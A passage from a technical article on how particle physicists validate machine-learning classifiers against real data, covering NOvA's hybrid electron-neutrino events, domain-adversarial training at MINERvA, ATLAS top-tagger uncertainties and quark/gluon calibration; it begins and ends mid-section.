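LHCb's physicists rely on the same assumption as the contest's control test, that the simulator's errors on Ds decays resemble its errors on the signal. They have better grounds for it than the competitors had, because they chose the inputs for physical reasons and measured and corrected the remaining disagreement, whereas a competitor only had to bring it below a threshold. They also did not pick their classifier from thousands of entries by its score on simulated signal. But they cannot check the efficiency directly without an observed signal. The agreement between LHCb and Belle II does not check it either, because two experiments that find no signal can report similar limits even if one has its efficiency wrong. If LHCb's true signal efficiency were 10 per cent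 lower than the calibrated value, the correct limit would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸.

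## Neutrino classifiers tested on events assembled from real data

A control sample is most useful when a classifier cannot tell it from the signal, which was not true of the control decays in the LHCb contest. Physicists at NOvA, a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab near Chicago, build a control sample that comes closer to this ideal. They take a real event of the wrong kind and replace the particle that makes it so with a simulated particle of the right kind.

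### Why NOvA lacks the events it needs

Neutrinos come in three types (electron, muon and tau) and can change type as they travel. The NOvA experiment sends a beam of muon neutrinos 810 km through the Earth to a detector in Minnesota, where physicists count how many arrive as electron neutrinos. They repeat the measurement with antineutrinos. The two counts help them determine the order of the neutrino masses and whether neutrinos and antineutrinos change type at different rates.

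A neutrino can be detected only when it strikes an atomic nucleus. A muon neutrino can then turn into a muon, which leaves a long, thin track, and an electron neutrino can turn into an electron, which produces a short, wide shower of particles. Both kinds of collision also knock protons, pions and other hadrons out of the nucleus, leaving debris around the collision point. Sometimes the neutrino escapes undetected and only the debris is seen. If the debris contains a neutral pion, the pion decays into two photons whose showers look much like an electron's, so these events are an important background to electron-neutrino events.

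The NOvA detector consists of long plastic cells filled with a liquid that gives off light when a charged particle crosses it. Layers of vertical and horizontal cells alternate, so each event produces two images, one from above and one from the side. Aurisano, Radovic and colleagues (2016), in *A Convolutional Neural Network Neutrino Event Classifier*, sorted these images with a convolutional network, which searches for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. They used 4.7 million simulated events, a fifth of them for testing. The network selected 49 per cent of the electron-neutrino signal, against 35 per cent for NOvA's earlier classifiers, at about the same purity. When they altered the calibration and light response in the simulation, the amount of selected signal changed by 1.6 per cent.

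That test compares one simulation with another. To measure the efficiency on real events, physicists would like a large sample of real electron neutrinos, but NOvA has none. Its near detector has the same design as the far one but is 1 km from the source of the beam, so the neutrinos that reach it have not had time to change type. Electron neutrinos make up less than 1 per cent of the beam from the start. The events a classifier selects there are a mixture of these neutrinos and misidentified events, and *First measurement of electron neutrino appearance in NOvA* (2016) counts all of them as background. Physicists found about 7 per cent more of them in data than in simulation. This excess could come from the beam, the model of neutrino collisions or the classifier, and physicists cannot tell which from the count alone.

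The far detector records very few signal events. Abubakar, Acero and colleagues (2025), in *Precision measurement of neutrino oscillation parameters with 10 years of data*, report 181 electron-neutrino candidates from the neutrino beam. They cannot calibrate the efficiency on these candidates, because they want to measure how many of them are electron neutrinos.

### Removing a muon and adding an electron

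NOvA's near detector records many muon neutrinos. The weak force acts on electrons and muons in the same way, so at a given energy, the other particles produced in a neutrino interaction are nearly the same whether it produces an electron or a muon. *Systematic Uncertainties and Cross-Checks for the NOvA Joint νμ+νe Analysis* (Gandrajula and Groh, 2018) describes how NOvA uses this similarity to make hybrid events.

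1. Physicists select a muon-neutrino event and delete the signals along the muon's track. Near the collision point the muon and the debris can share a cell, so there they subtract only the energy that a passing muon typically leaves.
2. They simulate an electron with the muon's starting point, direction and energy.
3. They add the electron's signals to the remaining debris and run the reconstruction again from the beginning.

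They do the same to simulated muon-neutrino events. This gives two samples with simulated electrons, one with real debris and the other with simulated debris. The network's efficiencies on the two samples agree at the 2 per cent level, for both neutrinos and antineutrinos. Gandrajula and Groh do not say how many hybrid events they used, so it is hard to judge how much of the 2 per cent could be due to chance. *A Review on Machine Learning for Neutrino Experiments* (2020) gives a smaller difference for NOvA, below 0.5 per cent.

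MINOS, an earlier experiment in the same beam, tested two classifiers this way before NOvA's network existed. *Recent Results from the MINOS experiment* (2009) reports a difference between data and simulation of −0.3 per cent for a neural network and −5.3 per cent for a method that compared each event with a library of simulated ones. Both classifiers used the same simulation, so the difference also depended on the classifier, and a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for another. MINOS used the two differences to correct its signal efficiencies.

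A 2 per cent error in signal efficiency is small for NOvA at present. In their main electron-neutrino sample, Abubakar and colleagues expected about 125 signal and 55 background events, and observed 169 in total. The error would change the expected signal by 2.5 events, while the random scatter on the observed total is 13.

### The part that stays simulated

The hybrid test checks the debris and its effect on the network. It does not test the electron, because both samples contain a simulated one and any error in its shower cancels in the comparison. Suppose the network accepts 60 per cent of hybrid events with simulated debris and 59 per cent of those with real debris, but only 50 per cent of real electron-neutrino events, because real electrons make wider showers than simulated ones. The hybrid test would not reveal this difference. It also leaves out events in which the debris hid the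 muon, since physicists can only remove a muon they have found.

For the electron's half of the event, NOvA uses muons that radiate. The far detector is on the surface, and about 148,000 cosmic-ray muons cross it every second. A muon that passes close to a nucleus can emit a photon, which starts a shower like an electron's. Physicists look for muon tracks that cross more than 30 layers, find the stretch where the energy per layer jumps, and subtract the muon, which leaves a real shower with no debris. Most of these showers point steeply downwards, while those from the beam are closer to horizontal, so physicists reweight the sample to match the angles of the signal. According to Gandrajula and Groh, the efficiencies on real and simulated showers then agree within 6 per cent for the neutrino selection and 3 per cent for the antineutrino selection. The agreement is less close than in the hybrid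 test, but the differences are within the systematic uncertainties on the predicted signal at the time, which were 7.9 and 5.9 per cent. NOvA has used both checks since it first adopted the network as its main classifier, according to *Recent Results of Electron-Neutrino Appearance Measurement at NOvA* (2016).

Together the checks cover both the shower and the debris of an electron-neutrino event, but never in the same event, so both could miss a simulation error that appears only where a real shower overlaps real debris. MINOS had a more direct check on the electron, because its physicists had fired a test beam of electrons into a detector. *Initial Results for Electron-Neutrino Appearance in MINOS* (2009) reports that the neural network's efficiency on these single electrons agreed with the simulation to within 2.6 per cent.

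Physicists at MicroBooNE, another Fermilab experiment, also labelled whole real events by eye to test a network that classifies each pixel of an event. According to the 2020 review, they and the network disagreed on less than 2 per cent of pixels. This method tests the network on complete real events, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the network and the physicists share.

NOvA also tries to make the network less sensitive to known weaknesses of the simulation. The largest systematic uncertainty comes from the energy calibration. According to *An Improved Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters by the NOvA Experiment* (2021), physicists multiply all the energies in each training event by a random factor, usually between 0.9 and 1.1. The network then learns to rely less on the absolute energy, and the calibration has a negligible effect on its decisions.

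Abubakar and colleagues follow the same classification procedure in the latest analysis. Before predicting the far detector's data, they correct the simulation with near-detector data. This reduces the systematic uncertainty on the predicted number of events from 12–18 per cent to 3–6.5 per cent, because errors common to both detectors largely cancel. The main text of their letter does not mention hybrid events, but the correction cannot replace them. As *First Results of νe Appearance Analysis and Electron Neutrino Identification at NOvA* (2015) explains, the correction to the electron-neutrino signal comes from muon neutrinos, which cannot reveal a mistake that the network makes only on electrons.

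### MINERvA's two competing losses

Multiplying the energies by a random factor works for an error physicists have already identified. Physicists at MINERvA, a third experiment in the same beam, tried a method that does not require knowing what is wrong. MINERvA measures how neutrinos interact with different nuclei. Its slabs of iron, lead and carbon stand between layers of light-emitting plastic, and physicists have to work out which slab the neutrino struck.

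In *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign each event to one of 11 segments, five of which contain the targets. Of the simulated events it placed in the second target, 94 per cent had started there, compared with 78 per cent for the older method, which followed tracks backwards. In the narrow gap between the fourth and fifth targets, the network did slightly worse, with 52 per cent against 54. The researchers think it had learned to assign borderline events to the targets, which are denser and so have more collisions. That is the best guess if the simulation's collision rates are right, but measuring those rates is MINERvA's purpose.

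They then turned to domain-adversarial training, where a domain is a source of events, such as simulation or data. It works like the adversarial training that makes a classifier ignore the mass, but the adversary sees the network's internal features and guesses which domain an event came from. The network has three parts. The first turns the images into a list of numbers, the features z. The second uses z to predict the segment, and its penalty, or loss, L_y comes from simulated events only, since only these have labels. The third, the domain classifier, is the adversary, and its loss L_d comes from both kinds of event. Training adjusts the domain classifier to make L_d small, but adjusts the features to minimise

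L_y − λ L_d,

with λ again setting the balance between the two.

A gradient-reversal layer allows all three parts to be trained at once. Training software works backwards from the loss to calculate a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. It then decreases the weight if the gradient is positive and increases it if the gradient is negative. The reversal layer sits between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by −λ. Suppose that increasing some weight in the first part raises L_y at a rate of 0.3 and L_d at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training increases the weight, which makes the domain harder to guess but worsens the prediction of the segment. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so training decreases the weight.

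Perdue and colleagues used a second, altered simulation in place of real data so they could score the result. They hid its labels during training and used them afterwards to count correct answers. In one test, they trained on a beam of lower energy than the one they tested on. In another, they trained on events with a low hadronic mass, where tracks dominate, and tested on events with more particle cascades. An ordinary network performed well despite both changes, so there was little for the adversary to correct.

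The third test changed the simulation of what happens inside the nucleus, where hadrons on their way out can collide with other protons and neutrons. Perdue and colleagues switched this rescattering off in the training simulation but left it on in the test, and the ordinary network became less accurate. Adding 1.2 million unlabelled events with rescattering to the 1.2 million labelled ones without it made up the loss. The adapted network did better than one trained on 1.2 million labelled events with the correct physics, but it was trained on twice as many events. When the physicists used 600,000 of each kind, to keep the total the same, the adapted network recovered only part of the loss.

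Nayak, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptive Graph Neural Networks for Neutrino Experiments*, found similar gains with a newer network that classifies individual signals in MicroBooNE's open simulated data. Their most realistic test changed how far drifting electrons spread out in the detector, using two values from MicroBooNE's simulations. The fraction of neutrino signals that the network kept fell from 0.97 to 0.87, and adversarial training raised it to 0.94. Under severe artificial noise, the score for identifying particles fell from 0.91 to 0.67. Adversarial training raised it to 0.86 but lowered the score on the original simulation to 0.88.

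### When the proportions differ

Domain-adversarial training can do harm if signal and background occur in different proportions in simulation and data. Suppose signal makes up half of the simulated events but only 10 per cent of the real ones. A network that classified both perfectly would label events as signal in those proportions. The domain classifier could use this difference to distinguish simulation from data, so training would tend to remove it. If the features had the same distribution in both domains, the network would have to label the same fraction of events as signal in both. A network that was still perfect on simulation would then label 50 per cent of the real events as signal, and at least 40 per cent of all real events would be wrongly accepted background. Its background rejection would be at most 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25.

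More generally, let π_sim and π_data be the true fractions of signal, and e_sim and e_data the fractions of events that the network gets wrong. The fraction that it calls signal can differ from the true fraction by no more than its error rate. If it calls the same fraction signal in both domains, then

e_sim + e_data ≥ |π_sim − π_data|.

In practice λ limits the damage, because the features only have to match approximately, but the risk remains for an experiment like NOvA. Aurisano and colleagues generated a third of their training events as if all the muon neutrinos had become electron neutrinos, to give the network enough examples of them. The true fraction in the far detector is unknown until the analysis is complete.

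Neither neutrino study seriously tests for this problem. Events were distributed similarly over MINERvA's segments in the two beam settings, and rescattering changes what leaves a nucleus but not which nucleus the neutrino struck. Nayak and colleagues made their substitute data by altering copies of the original events, so the proportions were identical.

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, tested it directly with a toy simulation of nine detectors that record particle showers from cosmic rays. The network estimates each shower's energy rather than a class, so the energy spectrum (the share of events at each energy) takes the place of the class proportions. Kharuk measured how far, on average, the predicted energies would have to move to reproduce the true spectrum, on a logarithmic energy scale from 0 to 1. When the simulation and data came from the same source, the distance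 was 0.003.

| What differs between simulation and substitute data | Error without adaptation | Error with ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the recorded pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Fall with distance and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 |

The network was already correct when only the spectrum differed, and adaptation made it worse. When the physics also differed, adaptation replaced the original error with one of about the same size in the opposite direction.

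Kharuk weights the simulated events in the adversarial loss. In the two-class example, each simulated signal event would get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and each background event 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weighted simulation would then contain 10 per cent signal, like the data, and the domain classifier could no longer use the proportions to tell the two apart. Others had already used such weights for classification, and Kharuk extended them to a continuous quantity. Since the true spectrum is unknown, the method estimates the weights from the network's predictions and updates them after each pass through the training data.

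The weights reduced the error from 0.09–0.29 to 0.03–0.09 when the spectra differed greatly and the signal also fell differently with distance. When the spectra already matched, the weights made the results worse, with an error of about 0.05 compared with 0.008–0.030 for ordinary adversarial training. The weights can also reinforce a mistake. In one setting the network overestimated the energies, which gave more weight to high-energy simulated events and pushed the estimates up further. In the hardest case, with all three differences and a poor initial guess at the spectrum, the weighted method had an error of 0.113, worse than the 0.07 without any adaptation. Kharuk then repeated the training, using each predicted spectrum as the next starting guess, and after a few rounds the error was 0.045.

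To decide whether adaptation was needed, Kharuk trained a second network to compress and reconstruct simulated events, then compared its reconstruction errors on simulation and on the substitute data. The errors were equal when only the spectrum differed, but about 20 times larger on the substitute data when the pulse shape or the fall with distance differed.

It is harder to tell whether adaptation has worked. Perdue and colleagues suggest monitoring the domain classifier and treating any performance better than random guessing as a sign of failure. But in Kharuk's experiments, the domain classifier's loss settled at the value for random guessing whether or not the adaptation had succeeded. A new classifier trained on the finished features identified the domain 94 per cent of the time after a successful adaptation, compared with 83 per cent without adaptation. To estimate the energy correctly,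 the network had to use the rate at which the signal fell with distance, and this rate also revealed the domain.

Kharuk instead repeats the training from different random starting points and looks for a value of λ at which the runs agree. Runs with λ near zero also agree, because they all keep the original error, so Kharuk excludes them and chooses the larger value at which the runs agree best. In the toy experiment, the error at the chosen λ was always within 25 per cent of the best achievable, which Kharuk could check because the true energies were known. In a real experiment, several runs could still agree on a wrong answer, and physicists would need a control sample such as NOvA's hybrid events to measure the adapted network's efficiency.

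## Top-quark taggers at ATLAS: accuracy against dependence on the simulation

Physicists need a suitable control sample to measure a classifier's efficiency in real data, and they have to repeat the measurement for every new classifier. Researchers who propose a new jet tagger therefore usually report its performance in simulation, without estimating how much worse it might do on real jets. The ATLAS collaboration's *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) compares six taggers on both their performance in simulation and this possible drop. In general, the taggers that rejected the most background also had the largest uncertainties.

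### The six taggers

The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often decays into two more quarks. If the top is moving fast enough, the particles from all three quarks merge into a single jet with three dense cores. A top tagger has to distinguish these jets from the much more common ones from a single light quark or gluon.

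The ATLAS physicists trained their taggers on about 9 million simulated jets, half of them from top quarks, and tested them on another 3.8 million. They used Pythia to generate the collisions and Geant4 to simulate the detector. The jets had transverse momenta (momenta perpendicular to the beam) from 350 to 5,000 GeV.

One tagger, the hlDNN, uses 15 quantities that physicists designed to describe a jet's shape, such as how closely its particles cluster around one, two, three or four directions. The other five use the individual particles as input.

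- The DNN is an ordinary network that takes up to 80 particles as one long list.
- The particle flow network (PFN) runs the same small network on every particle and adds up the outputs, so the order of the particles makes no difference.
- The energy flow network (EFN) is similar, but gives less weight to particles with low momentum.
- ParticleNet links each particle to its nearest neighbours and can use the relations between them.
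- ResNet 50, a network designed to classify images, takes a picture of the jet with 64 × 64 pixels, in which brightness represents momentum.

| Tagger | Adjustable parameters | Background rejection at 50% signal efficiency | Background rejection at 80% signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | 1,499,585 | 18.4 ± 1.1 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |
| EFN | 959,251 | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 5.7 ± 0.1 |
| hlDNN | 133,381 | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 10.4 ± 0.03 |
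| DNN | 876,641 | 73.0 ± 1.3 | 12.5 ± 0.1 |
| PFN | 754,501 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 14.6 ± 0.2 |
| ParticleNet | 764,887 | 155.8 ± 3.8 | 20.6 ± 0.4 |

At 50 per cent signal efficiency, ParticleNet accepts one background jet in 156 and the hlDNN one in 47. The uncertainties in the table cover only the limited size of the test sample and randomness in training, not mistakes in the simulation. The physicists measured the effect of that randomness by training each network ten times.

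### Shifted measurements and rival models

To estimate the effect of such mistakes, the physicists altered the test jets and reran the same trained taggers on them. For each alteration, the change in background rejection at 50 per cent signal efficiency gave one contribution to the uncertainty.

Some alterations represent imperfect knowledge of the detector. ATLAS measures charged particles mainly by their tracks, and neutral ones by clusters of energy in the calorimeter, the part of the detector that absorbs particles. For the tracks, the physicists removed some particles at random to allow for false tracks and for real ones that the software misses. They also shifted the momenta to allow for misaligned sensors. For the clusters, they scaled all the energies up or down, and blurred the energies and positions with random noise. Measurements on real data determined the size of these changes.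 For example, physicists had compared the energy that an isolated particle deposits with the momentum of its track, in both data and simulation.

Other alterations represent imperfect knowledge of the physics. For the background jets, the physicists compared two versions of Herwig that differed only in the particle shower, and two versions of Sherpa that differed only in whether they used the cluster or string model of hadron formation. For the top jets, they compared Pythia with Herwig, which differ in both the shower and hadron formation. Changing the top jets can affect the background rejection because the threshold is set to accept half of them. If Herwig's top jets get lower scores, the threshold has to be lowered, and more background gets through. The physicists also doubled and halved two energy scales that the calculation requires, but whose values are arbitrary and would make no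 difference if the calculation were exact.

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, so the largest ones dominate. For instance, contributions of 3, 4 and 12 per cent give a total of 13 per cent.

### The best taggers had the largest uncertainties

The physicists plot the total uncertainties for the five particle-based taggers but do not list the values. Taggers that rejected more background had larger relative uncertainties, except for ResNet 50. It had the worst rejection and still had a large uncertainty, so a weak tagger is not necessarily robust. ParticleNet was more sensitive than the EFN to shifts in the tracks, to the choice of model for showering and hadron formation, and to the choice of energy scales. For all the taggers, the theoretical uncertainties were larger than those from the detector, and at most momenta the models of showering and hadron formation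 contributed most.

These uncertainties do not necessarily cancel the gain in performance. ParticleNet's rejection would have to be 40 per cent lower on real jets than in simulation to fall to the PFN's simulated value, and 70 per cent lower to fall to the hlDNN's.

The importance of the extra uncertainty depends on the analysis. Suppose two taggers both accept half the signal. Tagger A has a rejection of 50 and an efficiency known to 5 per cent, while tagger B has a rejection of 150 and an efficiency known to 15 per cent. Physicists apply both to a sample with 15,000 background jets and know how much background to expect.

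- If the sample also contains 1,000 signal jets, each tagger accepts 500 of them, along with 300 background jets for A and 100 for B. The random scatter is then about 6 per cent of the signal for A and 5 per cent for B. With the uncertainty in the efficiency included, A measures the signal to about 8 per cent and B only to 16 per cent.
- If there are only 40 signal jets, each tagger accepts 20. The background scatters by 17 jets for A and by 10 for B, so the signal stands out by 1.2 times the scatter with A and by 2 times with B. An error of 15 per cent in the efficiency hardly matters here.

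The more powerful tagger therefore helps a search for something rare but may harm a precise measurement of a common process. The ATLAS physicists add that a scale factor can correct for a tagger that performs worse on real jets but cannot restore the lost performance.

They checked their method against real top quarks for one tagger, the hlDNN. Its measured scale factor was within the estimated range at all momenta from 350 to 1,000 GeV. Greif (2026) reviews the study in a doctoral dissertation, *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, and notes that the factor was consistently below 1. Greif takes this to mean that the tagger is less efficient on data than on simulation. The agreement with the estimated range supports the method, but the hlDNN does not use individual particles, and the study contains no such check for the taggers that do. The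 comparison of Pythia with Herwig also covered top jets only up to about 1,500 GeV. For the remaining three quarters of the momentum range, the physicists assigned the largest uncertainty they had found at lower momenta.

There is some evidence for the same trend in real data. Greif reports that the newest taggers for bottom-quark jets wrongly accept about a tenth as many light-quark jets as earlier ones, and that at ATLAS the gap between their performance in data and in simulation has also grown.

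### Infrared and collinear safety

The EFN has a smaller uncertainty because its design restricts it to infrared- and collinear-safe quantities. A quantity is infrared safe if it stays the same when a jet gains a particle of vanishing energy, and collinear safe if it stays the same when one particle splits into two that travel in the same direction. Quarks and gluons radiate in these two ways so readily that the standard calculations give finite answers only for safe quantities.

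Take a jet with two particles, one that carries 60 per cent of the momentum at a distance of 0.10 from the jet's axis, and one that carries 40 per cent at 0.15. A simple measure of its width is the average distance, weighted by momentum:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

Now let the first particle split into two equal halves that travel in the same direction, and add a particle with a thousandth of the jet's momentum at a distance of 0.5. The sum becomes

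0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.1205.

The width has hardly changed, but the number of particles has doubled from two to four, so only the width is safe. Unfortunately, the number of particles is useful for telling jets apart, since gluon jets tend to contain more particles than quark jets.

Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *Energy Flow Networks*, introduced both the EFN and the PFN. If particle i carries a fraction z_i of the jet's momentum and travels in direction n_i, the two networks compute

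EFN: F( Σ z_i Φ(n_i) )

PFN: F( Σ Φ(z_i, n_i) ),

where Φ and F are smaller networks that train together. In the EFN, a particle with no momentum adds nothing to the sum, and a particle that splits in half adds the same amount as before, because 0.6 Φ = 0.3 Φ + 0.3 Φ. The PFN has no such restriction. It can count particles, for example, by setting Φ to 1 for each of them.

Komiske and colleagues also showed that a large enough EFN can approximate any safe quantity. They write a particle's contribution as a constant plus terms in z, z², z³ and so on. They can drop the constant because infrared safety requires that a particle with z = 0 make no difference. Collinear safety allows them to replace each particle with two halves. This leaves the term in z unchanged but halves the term in z², because (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and shrinks the higher terms even more. The quantity has to stay the same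 however many times they repeat the split, so only the term in z can matter.

The authors suggested that a safe network might be less sensitive to errors in the simulation of hadron formation, and the ATLAS comparison agrees with this. But the EFN's rejection was only 23.8, about a quarter of the PFN's and half the much smaller hlDNN's.

Safety may not explain the whole difference. The PFN also received more information about each particle, and the ATLAS paper describes the input to the EFN's weighting as the logarithm of the momentum. If the logarithm itself served as the weight, the EFN was not strictly safe, because log 0.3 + log 0.3 does not equal log 0.6. How much safety reduces performance also depends on the rest of the design. Dolan and Ore (2020), in *Equivariant Energy Flow Networks for jet tagging*, added layers in which each particle's representation depends on the rest of the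 jet, and kept the network safe. On jets from W bosons, their network performed about as well as the PFN.

### A network that did well only in simplified simulation

ResNet 50's poor result was a surprise, because similar networks had done well in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used a simplified simulation, which describes the detector's response with a few formulas instead of following each particle through the material. *ParticleNet* (2019), which introduced the network of that name, gives rejections of 397 for ParticleNet, 302 for ResNeXt-50 (a close relative of ResNet 50) and 247 for the PFN, all at 50 per cent efficiency. *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (2019) also lists ResNeXt among the best taggers. The jets were different from those at ATLAS, so only the relative results are comparable. ResNeXt-50 had 76 per cent of ParticleNet's rejection in the simplified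 simulation, while ResNet 50 had only 12 per cent in the detailed one.

The ATLAS physicists suggest that the cells of the calorimeter could be responsible. The simplified simulation assumes that the cells are all the same size, but their size varies in the real detector and in the detailed simulation, so dividing a jet into equal pixels may create patterns with no physical meaning. Pixel size may also contribute. Each pixel is about 0.06 wide, in the same units as the distances above. The decay products of a 5,000 GeV top quark are only about 0.07 apart by the usual estimate (twice the particle's mass divided by its transverse momentum), so the three cores would nearly merge into one pixel.

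A physicist choosing a tagger from the simplified comparison could have picked ResNeXt over the PFN, but the results from the detailed simulation suggest that the PFN would have been the better choice.

### Does the choice of generator matter?

Before ATLAS, Barnard, Dawe and colleagues (2016) had tested a tagger with rival generators. In *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks*, they used jets from Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa to test an image network that identifies W bosons. At the same signal efficiency, background rejection differed between generators by up to 50 per cent. They warned that a network could learn the approximations of its training generator.

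Another possible explanation is that one generator produces jets that are easier to tell apart than another's, which would change any tagger's performance. *Image-Based Jet Analysis* (2020) points out that a much simpler tagger, with only two measured quantities, varied by a similar amount. *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging* (Aguilar-Saavedra, 2022) reports that, at a rejection of 10, the signal efficiency ranged from 0.40 to 0.56 for the network and from 0.35 to 0.52 for the simple tagger.

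Aguilar-Saavedra separated the two effects by training one tagger on Pythia jets and another on Herwig jets, then testing both on jets from each generator. The taggers used 19 quantities that describe a jet's shape, mass and momentum. The tests covered 18 kinds of signal, with two, three or four cores in each jet. When tested on the same jets, the two taggers performed almost equally well for jets with two cores and differed only slightly for those with three or four. Each tagger, however, performed noticeably differently on Pythia jets than on Herwig jets. Herwig's signal jets have less distinct cores, which makes them harder for either tagger to recognise.

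Other studies mostly agree. *Boosted W/Z Tagging with Jet Charge and Deep Learning* (2019) found similar but slightly worse results with Herwig jets. *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger* (Aguilar-Saavedra, Collins and Mishra, 2017), which used an earlier version of the two-generator test, found one clear exception, a hypothetical particle with about the mass of a W boson that decays into four bottom quarks. On Herwig's version of these jets, the tagger trained on Pythia did significantly worse than the one trained on Herwig. The training generator may therefore matter most for complicated, unobserved signals, which have no control sample.

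These results are consistent with those from ATLAS because the studies measure different effects. Using a poor generator for training makes a tagger suboptimal, and using one for testing biases the result. ATLAS kept the taggers fixed and changed only the test jets, so it measured the bias, which Aguilar-Saavedra also found to be significant.

Combining classifiers can also reduce the dependence on a generator. *ML-Based Top Taggers* (2023) reports that a network for tracks combined with a simpler classifier for calorimeter measurements rejected no more background than the network alone, but had a smaller systematic uncertainty.

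A more basic objection to all these tests, including ATLAS's, is that real jets may not lie between the two generators' predictions. If a tagger's efficiency is 0.50 on Pythia jets and 0.46 on Herwig jets, physicists might quote an uncertainty of 0.04. But if its efficiency on real jets is 0.40, the prediction from Pythia is wrong by 0.10. Aguilar-Saavedra acknowledges that simulation alone cannot show whether either generator describes real jets well enough. The 2017 paper recommends testing a tagger on real background jets in control samples, and perhaps training it on them too.

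Physicists still rely on the difference between the two programs. ATLAS's *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026), for example, uses the difference between Pythia and Herwig as its uncertainty for showering and hadron formation. This is reasonable when nothing better is available, but there is evidence that the objection matters in practice. ATLAS's *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) mentions recent measurements of the number of smaller jets inside a jet, which depends strongly on the shower. Various generators differed from the data by more than 50 per cent in these measurements.

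### Calibrating a quark/gluon tagger on real jets

That paper, from December 2025, describes ATLAS's newest tagger for separating quark jets from gluon jets and measures its efficiency in data. The tagger is a transformer, a type of network that takes all the other particles into account when it processes each one. The physicists trained it on 102 million jets simulated with Pythia. For jets near the centre of the detector with transverse momenta of 800 to 1,100 GeV, the simulation predicts a tall peak at gluon-like scores, but the peak in data was only 60 per cent as high.

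This does not show what went wrong. The simulation might predict the wrong scores for gluon jets, or it might predict the right scores but the wrong mixture of quark and gluon jets. Physicists could distinguish these possibilities with pure samples of each kind, but they only have mixtures. They therefore take events with two jets and separate the jet closer to the beam, which is more often a quark jet, from the more central one, which is more often a gluon jet.

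If they know the composition of both groups, they can solve for the two efficiencies. Suppose 70 per cent of the jets closer to the beam and 40 per cent of the central ones are quark jets, and the tagger labels 38 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second as quarks. Writing q and g for the fractions of quark and gluon jets that it labels as quarks,

0.7 q + 0.3 g = 0.38

0.4 q + 0.6 g = 0.26,

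which gives q = 0.50 and g = 0.10. ATLAS calls this the matrix method and takes the composition from Pythia. The answer is sensitive to it. If only 65 per cent of the jets closer to the beam were quark jets, the same data would give q = 0.55 and g = 0.07.

The newer method, called jet topics, estimates the composition from the data. Physicists look for the score at which jets closer to the beam are rarest relative to central ones. If only gluon jets have that score, the ratio of the two distributions there equals the ratio of the gluon fractions, which in the example is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the central distribution from the other one then removes all the gluon jets, and the remainder gives

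q = (0.38 − 0.5 × 0.26) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.50,

without using the 70 and 40 per cent.

In practice, some quark jets receive even the most gluon-like scores, and ATLAS uses simulation to correct for them. It also uses simulation to reweight the central jets, because the detector responds differently in the two regions. The method therefore reduces the dependence on the generators but does not remove it. In some ranges of momentum and angle, its uncertainties were up to 20 per cent smaller than those of the matrix method.

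The scale factor here is the efficiency in data divided by the efficiency in simulation. With a threshold that accepts half of the simulated quark jets, the scale factors for quark jets ranged from 0.88 to 1.30, with uncertainties of 10 to 70 per cent. For gluon jets, ATLAS applies the factor to the fraction that the tagger correctly rejects. These factors ranged from 0.61 to 1.05, with uncertainties of 10 to 95 per cent. The factors for both kinds of jet generally agree with 1, but when the uncertainty is 70 per cent, agreement is only weak evidence that the simulation is right. For central jets between about 100 and 500 GeV, the largest uncertainty came from comparing different shower models, so better calibration will also require better generators, or methods that depend on them even less.

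### Small shifts that ordinary checks miss

ATLAS's test for top taggers shifts the measurements by rules that take no account of how a tagger works. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, published in May 2026, instead searches for the small shifts that do the most damage to a particular network. The first section described the idea. The physicists tried it on three tasks, all with Pythia and a simplified detector simulation:

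- separating events with a pair of top quarks from events with a pair of W bosons, using 12 quantities and a small network of about 7,000 parameters;
- separating quark jets from gluon jets, using up to 50 tracks per jet and a network similar to ParticleNet with about 100,000 parameters;
- deciding whether the missing energy, the momentum carried away by undetected particles such as neutrinos, is above or below 60 GeV, using a transformer with about 400,000 parameters.

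They limited each shift to three times the measurement uncertainty. In the top-quark task, the uncertainty on transverse momentum was 2 per cent, so a 100 GeV jet could change by at most 6 GeV. Within these limits, an algorithm adjusted the events step by step to maximise

L − 0.5 χ² − 0.5 ⟨z²⟩,

where L is the network's classification penalty, χ² measures how much the histograms of the inputs change, and ⟨z²⟩ is the average squared shift in units of the uncertainty. The algorithm thus looks for shifts that cause mistakes, but pays a price for large shifts and for visible changes in the histograms.

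Between 2 and 3 per cent of the decisions changed, mostly for events already close to the threshold. The histograms and the correlations between pairs of inputs stayed almost the same. The physicists also trained a second classifier, with the same design as the first, to separate the original events from the shifted ones. It did no better than guessing, and in the top-quark task the area under its ROC curve was 0.495, where 0.5 is chance.

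The physicists then retrained each network on a mixture of original and shifted events. The table gives the signal efficiency at a fixed background rejection, first on original events and then on shifted ones. It also includes simple cuts (fixed limits on a few quantities) for comparison.

| Task | Network | Network after retraining | Simple cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top pairs or W pairs | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.603 → 0.614 | 0.394 → 0.394 |
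| Quark or gluon jets | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.806 → 0.802 | 0.571 → 0.563 |
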